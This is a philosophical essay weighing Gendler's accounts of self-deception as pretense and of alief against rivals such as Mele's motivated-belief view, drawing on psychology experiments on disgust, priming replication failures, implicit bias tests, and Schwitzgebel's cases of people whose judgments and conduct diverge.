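Gendler's main argument that self-deception is pretense starts from Velleman's view that belief aims at truth. She says self-deception does not, so it isn't belief. Porcher replies in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* that she has confused a state with the process that led to it. A belief can be the kind of state that is supposed to be true even if wishful thinking produced it, and Velleman himself allows that a man who thinks he is Napoleon may have induced a false belief in himself. Gendler accepts that biased thinking can produce beliefs, but she says that self-deceived people, unlike people who are merely biased, will not readily admit that their view is unjustified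 when someone points it out. Porcher answers that people who overrate their own abilities are just as stubborn. I think Porcher defeats her argument, but her proposal may still explain self-deception better than its rivals do.

### Alan and his collected papers

In *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, Doggett illustrates the view with Alan, a writer of worthless academic papers. Alan tells anyone who will listen that his work is great. He badgers Oxford University Press to publish his collected papers, and he attributes criticism to jealousy or small-mindedness. Yet he judges other people's work well and knows the Press's standards.

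On Gendler's view, Alan imagines that his work is great. The thought is so vivid that the work seems great to him, and it moves him to boast and to write to publishers. He may believe all along that the work is trash.

Alan's case casts doubt on the "only" premise in both the argument from words and the argument from actions. If Gendler is right, Alan's confidence and conduct both come from pretense, but an observer would have little reason to suspect it. His words and conduct mostly agree, so asking him and watching him would lead to the same wrong conclusion. Juliet's colleagues, by contrast, can tell that something is odd because her words and conduct conflict.

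Asking a self-deceived person whether she really believes the comforting proposition wouldn't help much in finding out what she believes. A child who says that her banana is a telephone will normally admit that it's a banana if someone asks her seriously. But Gendler thinks that a self-deceived person who reflects on her own mind, without inquiring too deeply, is likely to conclude falsely that she believes the proposition, because her pretense feels and works like a belief.

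If Alan does believe that his work is bad, the belief should sometimes affect his behavior. Suppose a printer offers to publish his papers if he mortgages his house to cover the cost. He could now lose his house if he is wrong, and he may suddenly find reasons to wait. That would fit Gendler's view that pretense takes over in many circumstances but not all. It would also fit the view that he believes in his work but isn't confident enough to risk his house on it, or doubts that good work sells. Showing him one of his own forgotten papers without his name on it would be even less decisive. He would probably call it poor, but that would only confirm that he has good taste when his pride isn't involved, not whether he had ever applied that taste to work he knew was his.

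### Why self-deception is unstable

Self-deceived people often react badly to reminders of the truth. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe an incident one of them saw at a gathering of doctoral students. A student who had nothing to show for about six years' work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend said with a smile that she was never going to finish it, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face. If she had simply been confident, the remark should not have made her so angry.

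Gendler can explain such reactions. On her account, the student wants to avoid an unwelcome truth, so she spends part of her time in an imagined world where it is false. She already believes what her friend says, so his remark spoils the pretense by drawing her attention back to that belief, not by giving her new evidence. The boy stuck in the mud ended the game of heroes and monsters in the same way. The belief would also give the student a reason to avoid conversations about her progress. The oncologist's behaviour fits the same pattern if his pretense guides what he tells his family while his belief that he is dying guides the letters and the will.

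Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offer two readings of the student's state of mind. She may have come to treat her own repeated announcements as evidence, and so been convinced that she would finish. Or she may have understood that her prospects were poor and announced the opposite almost as a ritual, without feeling convinced. Gendler's thesis fits neither reading exactly, because the first gives the student a real belief and the second removes the vividness that is supposed to make her pretense resemble one. An observer who saw only the sherry could not tell which of the three accounts was right.

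### Bob the troll

Doggett finds the view promising but doubts that it explains why self-deception is irrational. His counterexample is Bob, a six-year-old who is obsessed with trolls and acts like one all day. Bob thinks of himself as a fearsome troll, and when he thinks about food, he thinks of rotting flesh. He believes that he is a person, but his pretense is vivid and guides much of what he does. He therefore fits Gendler's description as well as Alan does, but he is not irrational for being absorbed in a game.

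Gendler says irrationality arises when something imaginary "inappropriately" comes to play the role of something real. But this doesn't explain why Alan's pretense is inappropriate and Bob's is appropriate. She also says the self-deceived pretend because they wish the world were different, but Bob may well wish he were a troll, so such a wish may not distinguish him from Alan.

The best reply uses her point about false beliefs. Alan wrongly thinks that he believes his work is great, while Bob isn't tempted to think that he believes he is a troll. This separates the two cases and treats the irrationality as a failure of self-knowledge. But it also makes pretense less important to the explanation, because a person could make the same mistake about some other state that felt like belief.

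Doggett suggests that alief, the automatic reaction that Gendler described in later work, might explain self-deception better than pretense does. Gendler holds that it is irrational to have an alief that conflicts with one's beliefs, but not to imagine something that conflicts with them. On an alief theory, Alan would therefore be irrational, while Bob would merely be playing. But the theory would have trouble explaining Alan's campaign to win over a publisher, because writing proposals and answering objections takes more thought than an automatic reaction does.

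### Actions that self-deceived people choose

Van Leeuwen claims that people choose to act on what they imagine only if they believe they are in a suitable setting, such as a game. Porcher's second objection is that Alan would then have to believe he is only pretending to be talented. If Alan believed that, he probably wouldn't pester Oxford University Press.

Gendler's defenders could reply that Alan needs some belief about his setting but needn't think of it as a setting for pretense. He might act on his fantasy only where he registers that failure would do him little harm. Wei (2020), in *The role of pretense in the process of self-deception*, rejects Gendler's conclusion but doesn't assume that people who pretend always know that they are pretending. If people can pretend without knowing it, a self-deceiver's pretense need not be self-defeating.

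This reply works less well for actions with high stakes. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* describes a businessman, already deep in debt, who keeps starting hopeless ventures. In one, he plans to sell car batteries in a beach town whose population falls from 30,000 in summer to 3,000 for the rest of the year. He ignores his family's objections and asks for a large loan. If he believed the business would fail, that belief should show when he seeks the loan, as Alan's should when he has to mortgage his house. It is much more natural to say that the businessman believes in his plan. Gendler could exclude him from the clearest cases, but her theory would then leave out some of the most harmful self-deception.

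Porcher's other example fits Gendler's account better. A single mother sees growing evidence that her boyfriend has a sexual interest in her daughter. She does nothing and stops asking questions because the subject upsets her too much. If she were sure that he was harmless, she would not need to avoid the subject. She may believe that he has this interest and imagine otherwise to escape the thought, as Gendler would say, or she may only suspect it.

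The philosophers Christoph Michel and Albert Newen raise the more general problem that Gendler's pretense must be enough like belief to explain a self-deceiver's confidence and conduct, yet enough like imagining to coexist with knowledge of the truth. Daydreams coexist with that knowledge but rarely produce such confidence or conduct. Unless we have a reason independent of Gendler's theory to think a single state can do both, "pretense" may just be a name for whatever state explains self-deception.

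### Pretending first and believing later

Wei also gives pretense a role in self-deception, but at an earlier stage. Wei describes self-deception as a process that often starts with pretense and, if it succeeds, ends with a belief or similar attitude that the person ought not to have. Porcher also accepts that pretense can be one way people deceive themselves.

This could happen to Alan. Doggett remarks that self-deception often begins as an attempt to deceive others, and that Alan might first praise his work so that others will think well of it. Some may compliment him, out of politeness or because they are impressed. If he remembers the compliments but forgets that he sought them, after a few years he will have what looks to him like evidence of talent. By then he could take out a loan to publish his papers because he sincerely believes they are good.

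The revision explains the businessman's loan better than Gendler's theory does, and it still explains why some self-deceivers avoid the truth, since they may not have finished persuading themselves. Gendler can reply that many people never finish. A vivid fantasy might guide most of what a person does for decades while she still believes the truth. Wei would have to say that she has not yet succeeded in deceiving herself. Most people would call her self-deceived anyway, so the dispute is partly about who counts as self-deceived. Whether Alan now believes that his work is good is still a factual question. His boasts and letters don't answer it, because he could have produced the same ones before or after he persuaded himself.

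### Ordinary beliefs with a motive behind them

Mele thinks that none of this apparatus is necessary. In his view, self-deceived people usually just have a false belief that they want to be true. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats relevant evidence in a way that her motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way.
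4. The evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better.

His example is Don, whose article a journal has just rejected. Don hopes the referees were wrong and decides they misunderstood a crucial but complex point. When he rereads everything a few weeks later in a calmer mood, he sees they were right. He did not first believe that his paper deserved rejection and then talk himself out of it. His hope affected how he read the comments, and he ended up with one belief, which was false.

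There is good evidence that wishes can affect people's judgment in this way. Mele cites an experiment in which Ziva Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a disease linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made much less difference, and heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When the article described only modest risks, the women who consumed a lot were no more sceptical than the other women. It would be strange to say that these women were pretending, because they read a threatening claim and gave it less credit than they otherwise would have.

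Alan could be a stubborn version of Don. If so, he believes that his work is great, and both ordinary inferences about him are correct.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that bias doesn't explain why self-deceived people get so upset when challenged, rather than simply enjoying their false beliefs. Mele's account has an answer. He points out that a husband may believe that his wife is faithful and still treat her with distrust, without also believing that she is having an affair. The husband need only think there is a significant chance that he is wrong. Mele later added a conscious belief of this kind to his conditions for self-deception. Doubt about something important is unpleasant, and a person who has it may well want to avoid the subject.

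So Mele can explain much of the behaviour that seemed to favour Gendler, using mental states that everyone already accepts. His explanation is weakest for someone like the oncologist. A man who thought he was probably healthy might draft a will as a precaution, but he would be less likely to start writing farewell letters. It's more plausible that the oncologist believes he is dying, so something else has to explain what he tells his family. If he is sincere with them, pretense is a reasonable candidate.

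### The cold-water experiment

Psychologists have also tried to show experimentally that a self-deceived person can have two contradictory beliefs. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, and to do it again after some exercise. Before the second trial, the students heard some false claims about the heart. They were all told that people have one of two types of heart and that one type goes with better health and a longer life. Half were also told that people with the healthy type tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the other half that they tolerate it worse.

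Keeping an arm in cold water for longer could at most seem to be a sign of a healthier heart, since it cannot make anyone's heart healthier. The students still changed how long they lasted in whichever direction suggested a healthier heart, with some enduring the water for longer than before and others giving up sooner.

*Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), a PsyBlog article by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, reports what the 38 students said afterwards. Twenty-nine denied changing their times on purpose and nine admitted it, although many of the nine also claimed that the water temperature had changed. Sixty per cent of the deniers thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 20 per cent of those who admitted it. One would expect this difference if the deniers had fooled themselves and the others had not. But the evidence is weak, because 20 per cent of nine is about two people.

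Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their times and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that they tried and that most denied it sincerely, but he rejects the claim that they unconsciously believed they had tried, because the results can be explained without it. A student's wish for a healthy heart and her belief that a longer or shorter time would be a sign of one could lead her to try to change her time without believing, even unconsciously, that she was trying. He compares her to Ann, who enrolls in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. Ann is wrong about her motive, and she needn't have an unconscious true belief about it.

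Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever made the students shift their times had to register both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they were aiming for. It had to produce false evidence, not just misread existing evidence. This is a fair point about how much Mele's account requires of motivation. But a student could hold on for longer without estimating her natural limit, just by deciding several times that she could stand it a little more. Even if some process in her did register the difference, she might not believe what it registered. Mele makes a similar reply about an experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, in which people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice still showed skin responses typical of recognising it. He suggests that the body may react to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than belief requires.

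A later study supports a third account of the deniers, that they were unsure why they had acted as they did. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women changed how much pain they tolerated when they thought their tolerance indicated the future quality of their skin, while their ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that such people divide their confidence between two explanations, that they chose to hold out and that something beyond their control made them do so, and then give more weight to whichever suits them. Pain tolerance lends itself to this because few people know how much of it they control. A woman who is unsure whether she tried harder can sincerely say that she didn't, without pretending or holding contradictory beliefs.

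## Alief: automatic reactions that run against belief

Visitors hesitate on the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon, although they are sure that it will hold them. Neither self-deception nor pretense explains this. Gendler thinks they hesitate because of a mental state that is associative, automatic and arational, so she coined the word *alief* for it. If she is right, a person's reactions can conflict with her belief even when she reports that belief accurately.

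### The three parts of an alief

On Gendler's definition, a typical alief represents something, carries a feeling and readies the body to act. These parts tend to become active together because the person's own experience, or that of her ancestors, has linked them. Something in her surroundings or one of her own thoughts triggers them, whether or not she notices. In a companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), Gendler describes an alief more simply as a tendency, inborn or acquired by habit, to react in a certain way to what seems to be present.

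The glass-floored, horseshoe-shaped walkway extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim. When a visitor steps onto it, she seems to see the edge of a cliff (the representation). She feels afraid, and her muscles prepare to pull her back. A *New York Times* reporter saw one woman gripping the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. Stepping onto a wooden porch also sets off associations, but they prepare a person to walk forward, which she already means to do, so an explanation of her behaviour doesn't need to mention them.

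In the case of the missing wallet, the borrowed banknotes in Gendler's hand triggered a representation of a lot of loose cash that ought to be somewhere safe, and a readiness to make the familiar movements of getting out a wallet. The feeling is harder to identify, though it may have been slight unease about carrying so much loose money. Gendler allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a clear readiness to move. This lets her count the wallet case as alief, but makes it harder to say which automatic reactions would not be aliefs.

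An alief can be useful. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast knows that it is 9:40 when the watch shows 9:45, but seeing the later time still makes her hurry.

An alief readies a movement without carrying it out, so a frightened visitor can still walk to the middle of the glass. According to Gendler, an alief, unlike a belief, activates behaviour directly, without needing a desire to go with it.

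Gendler is less certain about the grammar of "alieve". In the strict usage, a visitor alieves the whole bundle of appearance, fear and retreat. It is more natural to say that the visitor believes the walkway is safe but alieves that it is dangerous, though this makes alief sound like an attitude to a proposition. Gendler mostly keeps to the strict usage and admits that she may have chosen wrongly.

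### Why it might be neither belief nor imagining

Price had already described something similar, which he called a half-belief. A man steps off the pavement into a muddy street rather than walk under a ladder, though he wouldn't admit, even to himself, that ladders bring bad luck. When he is about to miss a train, he walks under the ladder without a qualm. Gendler thinks her own cases are different, because she could get used to a glass bridge but couldn't throw off her fear of it just because the circumstances had changed. If the bridge were the only way across a chasm to the station, being late would not make her forget the drop. If her child were in danger on the other side, she thinks she would cross, but she would still shudder, even though she would be as sure of the bridge as if it were opaque.

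Gendler distinguishes alief from belief because an alief may persist even when the person knows it is misplaced. Alief also differs from imagining because it isn't voluntary. Nobody can decide to be frightened of a porch, for example. Gendler faults people whose aliefs conflict with their beliefs, because they aren't reacting to the world as they take it to be, but she doesn't fault people who merely imagine something false. People can change their aliefs only indirectly, by building new habits. They can do this knowingly, whereas someone who tricks herself into a belief has to stop being aware of the trick.

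Aliefs sometimes follow the evidence. *Gendler on alief* (Nagel, 2011) discusses a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two of the decks paid well at first but lost money overall. Before players reported any difference between the decks, they had begun to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad ones, and to favour the good ones. The average player had a hunch only by about the fiftieth card, and most could explain it by the eightieth. Critics replied that the players knew more early on than Bechara's questions had brought out, but they accept that people can choose well without consciously consulting such knowledge.

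Considered judgment can also go wrong because people try to be consistent. Nagel describes a 1959 experiment in which people spent an hour on tedious tasks with spools and pegs, then accepted either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it had been fun. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks more highly than those who got $20, apparently because they had no other way to justify what they had said. In a similar later experiment, Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack found that low payment changed people's explicit attitudes but not their automatic ones.

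So automatic reactions can sometimes be more accurate than beliefs. The two seem to differ in the kind of evidence that changes them. A visitor will believe that the glass is safe as soon as someone she trusts tells her so, but she may need a dozen crossings to stop flinching.

### Rozin's fudge and cyanide

Gendler argues for the stronger claim that an alief doesn't involve regarding anything as true, even in the way imagining does. Her evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who studied how educated adults react to harmless things that resemble or have touched something nasty.

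Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, gave people a square of good chocolate fudge. After the subjects ate it, the researchers offered them two more pieces from the same batch, one shaped like a disc or muffin and the other like realistic dog faeces. The subjects knew that only the shape was different, but they were very reluctant to eat the faeces-shaped piece. They also disliked putting a new piece of rubber in their mouths if it looked like vomit, though they didn't mind a sink stopper of similar size and material.

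In another of these studies, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle would get the label "sugar" and which would get "sodium cyanide". Afterwards they were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide, even though they knew this was foolish. So far, one could say that they were imagining cyanide in the bottle and that the thought put them off.

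Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Bonnie Ross changed the label in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (1990). The experimenter poured sugar from a Domino box into two brown bottles, and the subject again put one label on each. One label now read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. Using separate new spoons, the experimenter added sugar from each bottle to its own cup of unsweetened red Kool-Aid. Subjects were still reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not poison" bottle, although the effect was somewhat weaker than before.

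Gendler argues that imagining can't explain this. The subject believes there is no cyanide, and if the label makes her imagine anything, she imagines that there is none. She doesn't in any way regard cyanide as present. The word "cyanide" alone has set off the usual associations with danger.

This argument moves too quickly, because people don't imagine only what a label describes. Someone who sees a red skull may briefly picture poison, whatever word is next to it, and that could be enough to put her off. Gendler considers a similar reply and finds it incredible that an idea the person has consciously rejected all along should affect how she moves. But this is close to what Gendler thinks an alief does.

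Gendler's more general argument is better. If someone knows that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same substances, and keeps this in mind, then imagining that a drink is not poison amounts to imagining that it is safe to consume. Yet the two phrases may still make that person feel very differently about drinking it. Similarly, a person with a fear of the number thirteen may dislike seeing "13" but not "7 + 6". Gendler concludes that these reactions depend on the particular words or images that trigger them, and not just on what they mean. So what a person imagines to be true can't be the whole explanation of the Kool-Aid experiment, though imagining may still have played a part.

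### What people will pay to avoid

Gendler says that people in her cases would bet money on what they say they believe. Rozin, Grant and colleagues tested something close to this in *Head versus heart* (2007). In 2002, they asked 152 people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia to imagine wearing a laundered sweater for three hours, alone in a room, after a convicted murderer had worn it for a day. Some rated how pleasant this would be, and only 17 per cent of them rated it no worse than wearing a new sweater. Others said how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, and 66 per cent of them would pay nothing. The researchers also compared ratings and payments from 32 students who gave both, two months apart. In 20 of the 64 comparisons, only one of the two answers showed any aversion, and in 19 of those it was the rating.

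This partly supports Gendler, since most people wouldn't pay to avoid a danger they say doesn't exist. But a feeling may be real and still not be worth paying to avoid. The third of the jurors who would pay something may half believe that the murderer has left something of himself in the wool, or they may want to avoid three hours of feeling uneasy. A bet about whether the sweater is harmful would separate these possibilities better than a price for not wearing it. All the choices were also hypothetical.

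Few people dispute that Rozin's effects are real. Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?* accepts that people consistently prefer a glass labelled "H2O" to one labelled "vomit" when both contain the same water, but questions whether "magical thinking" accurately describes what goes on in their heads. Such reactions may influence what people come to believe. Ryan Doran argues that the mere sight of something disgusting can trigger an alief of contamination. He uses these aliefs to explain the old theory, sincerely believed by many people, that a pregnant woman's experiences could mark or deform her child.

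### Priming experiments and their replication

Gendler also relied on extensive research on *priming*, in which a word or image activates an idea and so affects what someone does next. In a study by John Bargh and colleagues, people made sentences out of jumbled words and then had to find the experimenter, who was talking to someone else. Most of those given words such as "aggressively" and "bother" interrupted within ten minutes. Fewer than half of those given neutral words did, and almost none of those given words such as "respect" and "patiently". The groups did not differ in how polite they thought the experimenter was. In another Bargh study, people who had read words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", walked more slowly to the elevator afterwards. Gendler suggested that they alieved something like "Old. Tired." without being aware of it.

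Gendler thought hundreds of studies had put the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt, but later studies failed to replicate some of the results she cited. In *Behavioral Priming*, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the elevator study with 120 people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found that the words had no effect. In a second experiment, people who had read the words did walk more slowly, but only when the experimenters expected them to. Gendler also cited work by Lawrence Williams and Bargh, in which plotting two dots far apart on graph paper made people report weaker attachments to their families and lower estimates of the calories in unhealthy food. In *Priming of Social Distance?*, Harold Pashler and colleagues (2012) repeated these experiments and found neither effect.

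Gendler can give up these priming studies and keep the walkway and fudge examples, which don't depend on them. The studies didn't show a conflict between alief and belief, since the people who walked slowly to the elevator hadn't sincerely said that they were walking briskly. They mattered to Gendler because they seemed to show that aliefs constantly guide ordinary behaviour without being noticed. She suggested that almost any image or description, even one that a person explicitly rejects, affects what that person is ready to do. Without reliable priming effects, there is much less reason to think that alief has such a large role outside the striking cases.

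### One state or several

The philosopher Andy Egan raised the worry that an alief is only a combination of familiar mental states. A visitor sees what looks like a cliff, feels afraid and gets ready to retreat. Philosophers already have names for each of these states, so it isn't obvious that the visitor is in a further state called an alief. Gendler replies that needing several words to describe a state doesn't show that it is made of several states. She suspects that undivided states come first and that separate beliefs and desires may develop out of them. An infant's earliest associations, for example, may run together a mother's face, warmth and the movements of drinking.

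Nagel points out that each part seems to cause the next. The sight of the drop makes the visitor anxious, and her anxiety makes her hesitate. If so, the parts and their interaction appear to explain her behaviour without our having to treat them as a bundle. The parts can also occur separately. A guard who works on the walkway sees the same drop every day and presumably isn't afraid of it. Gendler would say that he has acquired a new alief, but it is simpler to say that he stopped being afraid.

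Fear of spiders is a harder case for Gendler's account. People with a phobia of spiders generally know that their fear is irrational, yet many would refuse a treat if a spider had touched its sealed wrapper. Nagel reports a study by Peter de Jong and colleagues that found no significant difference between phobic and other people on several measures of automatic associations between spiders and unpleasant things, though one would expect these associations to be unusually strong in phobic people. De Jong and colleagues concluded that other people can override the automatic reaction, while phobic people can't or don't try. Gendler could accept that everyone has the same alief about spiders, but then the alief doesn't explain why phobic people refuse the treat and others eat it. She has also said little about what enables people to override their aliefs.

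### Whether ordinary beliefs and desires are enough

Alief would be unnecessary if beliefs and desires could explain the same behaviour. Nagel considers whether people in these cases have desires so strong and inflexible, such as a desire not to fall, that the mere appearance of danger triggers them. This proposal still departs from the ordinary model, in which someone who wants not to fall steps back because she believes that she might. If an appearance that she knows to be false can take the place of that belief, then something other than belief is helping to cause her behaviour, which is most of what Gendler argues.

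A more promising explanation is that people want to avoid the feeling itself. A man who turns down the fudge may correctly believe that eating it would disgust him, and he doesn't want to feel disgusted. He is acting on a true belief and a sensible desire. This explains the fudge and the sweater well, since people have time to choose in those cases, but it assumes that an object can disgust someone who knows it is harmless. It doesn't explain why Gendler searched her bag for her wallet. She wasn't avoiding any feeling, and she had no belief that would have made the search worthwhile.

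Gendler's search for her wallet may not need to be explained by a belief at all. Glüer and Wikforss argue that if alief is different enough from belief, neither the explanation nor the action it explains is recognisably intentional. Gendler's fingers were moving through the bag, but it is unclear that she was doing this for a reason, any more than someone scratching an itch in her sleep. If she wasn't, the premise that only beliefs and desires produce action can survive, because it covers only actions done for reasons. But an observer would have to know whether a movement was done for a reason before drawing any conclusion about belief from it, and rummaging in a bag looks the same either way.

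Animal behavior is also hard to explain by alief alone. Gendler thinks that animals share aliefs with us, and her demanding account of belief suggests that they have no beliefs. But a hungry animal goes to where it has found food before, while a full one stays where it is. Nagel notes that Gendler would have to either give the two animals different aliefs or let aliefs combine with desires. The first option could require a separate alief for every change of appetite, and the second would make alief look much more like belief.

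### Associations or propositions

In *Against Alief* (2013), Eric Mandelbaum poses a dilemma for Gendler. She allows that an alief may represent a proposition, such as "this bottle contains cyanide", but he can't see how such an alief would differ from a belief. Someone who believes that there is a tiger in her bed also feels fear and gets ready to run. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and a person's surroundings or internal state can activate them. Mandelbaum cites some early evidence that all concepts carry a faint positive or negative feeling, which would mean that all beliefs do too. One coffee mug in the cupboard, for example, may seem slightly nicer than the next.

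The other possibility is that an alief contains only associations. "Salt" may bring "pepper" to mind, but the pair isn't true or false, and nothing follows from it. This would make aliefs different from beliefs, but Mandelbaum thinks they could no longer explain what Rozin's subjects did. Gendler describes their alief as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum objects that this leaves open what to avoid, since there are two glasses on the table and a mere association between cyanide and danger doesn't pick out one of them.

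Gendler could answer that perception picks out what the subject avoids. People jerk their hand away from a hot stove without first forming a thought about it, and a subject could shrink in the same way from whatever is next to the frightening label. This is hard to assess from the Kool-Aid experiment. The label was on the bottle, and the subject was reluctant to drink from a cup that contained some of the bottle's sugar. She may have been keeping track of where the sugar went, which looks like reasoning. But each cup also stood in front of its own bottle, so she may have just disliked the cup nearer the frightening label. Switching the cups in full view of the subjects would help decide between these explanations. If they still avoided the cup with sugar from the "poison" bottle when it stood in front of the other bottle, Mandelbaum would have the better explanation.

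His argument that aliefs share all their features with beliefs is less convincing. Many of the features he lists appear in Gendler's description of a typical alief, but she doesn't use them to tell alief from belief. She tells them apart by the fact that an alief persists after the person is convinced it is misplaced. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will stop believing it when she finds that it is a rolled-up blanket. If she still can't bring herself to lie down, her belief in the tiger doesn't explain why.

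### What implicit bias tests predict

Gendler's theory seems to fit Juliet well. She is the professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. On this theory, she believes what she says but alieves something else, though other philosophers disagree. Psychologists have also tried to measure the kind of automatic association she would have, so researchers can test whether such associations guide what people do.

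The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test. In the version about race, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as she can. In one round, she presses the left key for black faces and unpleasant words, and the right key for white faces and pleasant words. In another, black faces share a key with pleasant words. If she is consistently faster in the first round, psychologists infer that she associates black people with unpleasant things more readily than she does white people. She never has to state her opinion. Researchers have also adapted the test for language models.

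If the test measures an alief that drives behaviour, people with higher scores should behave worse. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, combined the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between scores and behaviour or other outcomes, and 0.24 for attitudes to black and white people. Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, put the figure for race and ethnicity at about 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the scores in the race studies account for about 2 to 6 per cent of the differences in how people behave. That might matter across thousands of hiring decisions, but a score is very little help in predicting how one professor will behave.

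The average could be low even if the effect is strong in some circumstances. According to a 2009 review that Nagel cites, such measures mainly predict behaviour when people have little opportunity or motivation to control themselves. An alief theorist would expect this, because people can control an automatic reaction when they are thinking about what they are doing. On this account, Juliet's score should predict her momentary surprise at a clever remark better than it predicts a grade she considers for ten minutes.

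If the score reflects the cause of the behaviour, changing the score should change the behaviour too. Scores on measures like this can change. Nagel describes experiments by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio, who showed white Americans a long stream of pictures and words that often paired black faces with good things and white faces with bad ones. The participants thought the study was about attention and didn't notice the pattern. Afterwards they no longer showed the usual bias on a test of how quickly they recognised positive words after seeing a black face, and the effect was still there two days later. Their answers to questions about race were no different from those of people who hadn't seen the pattern.

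*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Patrick Forscher and colleagues, 2019) covers nearly 500 studies of attempts to change people's scores on implicit measures. The scores did change, usually by a small amount, but there was no sign that this led people to behave differently. Most of the studies used a single short session, which may be too little to alter a habit of many years. It is also possible that the tests pick up associations that most people in a society share and that have little to do with how any one of them treats others.

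The weak results mean that a psychologist couldn't infer from Juliet's score how she treats her students. She may still have aliefs about race, since the test may be a poor measure of them. If Juliet wants to know whether she grades fairly, she would learn more by marking essays with the names removed and comparing those marks with her usual ones.

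## Rival verdicts on people whose judgments and conduct disagree

Suppose Juliet marks the anonymous essays and finds that she does undervalue her black students' work. She would know more about her conduct, but philosophers would still disagree about what she believes. Schwitzgebel compares their answers by applying them to three invented people.

### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Juliet has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equality compelling. But when she looks over a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She needs more evidence to believe that a black job applicant is able, and she expects less wit from a black cashier. She sometimes deliberately reads black students' comments generously, which can turn into condescension.

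Kaipeng has accepted the Stoic doctrine that death is not bad. He can recite the arguments and finds them compelling each time. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also takes more precautions against dying than his duty to stay alive requires.

Ben is the driver who keeps heading for the closed bridge. When he read the email about the closure, he realised at once that he would need another route. He also forgets to allow extra time, and gets his wife to fetch the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the cleaner's.

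Kaipeng, like Juliet, may know all this about himself and still not change much, whereas Ben's confusion ends when he sees the bridge, at least until the next morning. So a verdict that is right for Ben may not be right for Kaipeng or Juliet.

### Believing what one judges

According to Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler, all three believe what they sincerely affirm, and habit or alief explains the conduct that doesn't fit.

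Zimmerman argues from the way we criticise people. In his version of Ben's case, a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be. We wouldn't call him ignorant or try to persuade him that the bin had moved, so we don't treat him as someone with a false belief. Schwitzgebel replies that we partly do treat such people that way. Ben's wife can remind him of the email, and Ben can call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open. Other Stoics can accuse Kaipeng of a muddled attitude to death.

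Gendler holds that beliefs, unlike aliefs, must change as soon as the evidence does. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, answers that considered opinions often fail this test. He imagines a teenager who thinks he can get a good job without much work. The teenager changes his mind when friends tell him that the job market has become harder, but ignores the same news from his family. Another example is a student of set theory who accepts that some infinities are larger than others only after reading watertight proofs several times. If beliefs had to respond to only some evidence, these opinions would count, but so would many automatic responses. For example, a baseball fielder who can't say where a ball will land still runs to the right place by watching it. Reflection can even make people less accurate. Marley-Payne cites a 1999 experiment in which basketball experts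 predicted a game's result less well if they first had to analyse their reasons.

Gendler could reply that her requirement is a norm, and that the teenager *ought* to listen to his family even if he doesn't. But Juliet also ought to expect more of her black students once she has seen their work, so the norm doesn't distinguish her opinions from her reactions.

Juliet is the hardest of the three for Zimmerman and Gendler, because much of her bias consists of judgments. She reads an essay and concludes that it is weak, or interviews an applicant and concludes that someone else is brighter. A visitor can tremble on the glass walkway without concluding anything about the strength of the glass. Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that this visitor believes the floor is solid.

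### Believing what one's conduct shows

David Hunter gives the opposite verdict in at least some cases. In a manuscript that Schwitzgebel discusses, Hunter defines believing something as being disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Juliet mostly treats black people as if they were less intelligent, so on this definition she believes that they are. When she denies it, she is rejecting a belief she holds, much as a smoker may want a cigarette and disown the desire, and Hunter calls such beliefs alienated.

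Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose, he would attribute the racist belief to Juliet rather than the egalitarian one, since her students and colleagues mostly have to deal with her unguarded behaviour. But he thinks Hunter's definition counts against calling it a full belief. Someone who rejects a proposition as false is, in that respect, not treating the world as if it were true. Juliet's arguments against racial inferiority and her shock at open racism are part of her conduct, just as her grading is.

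Hunter's verdict fits Ben worst. He drives as if the bridge were open, but he would take another route if his wife mentioned the closure. It would be strange to say that he believed all along that the bridge was open and merely disowned the belief.

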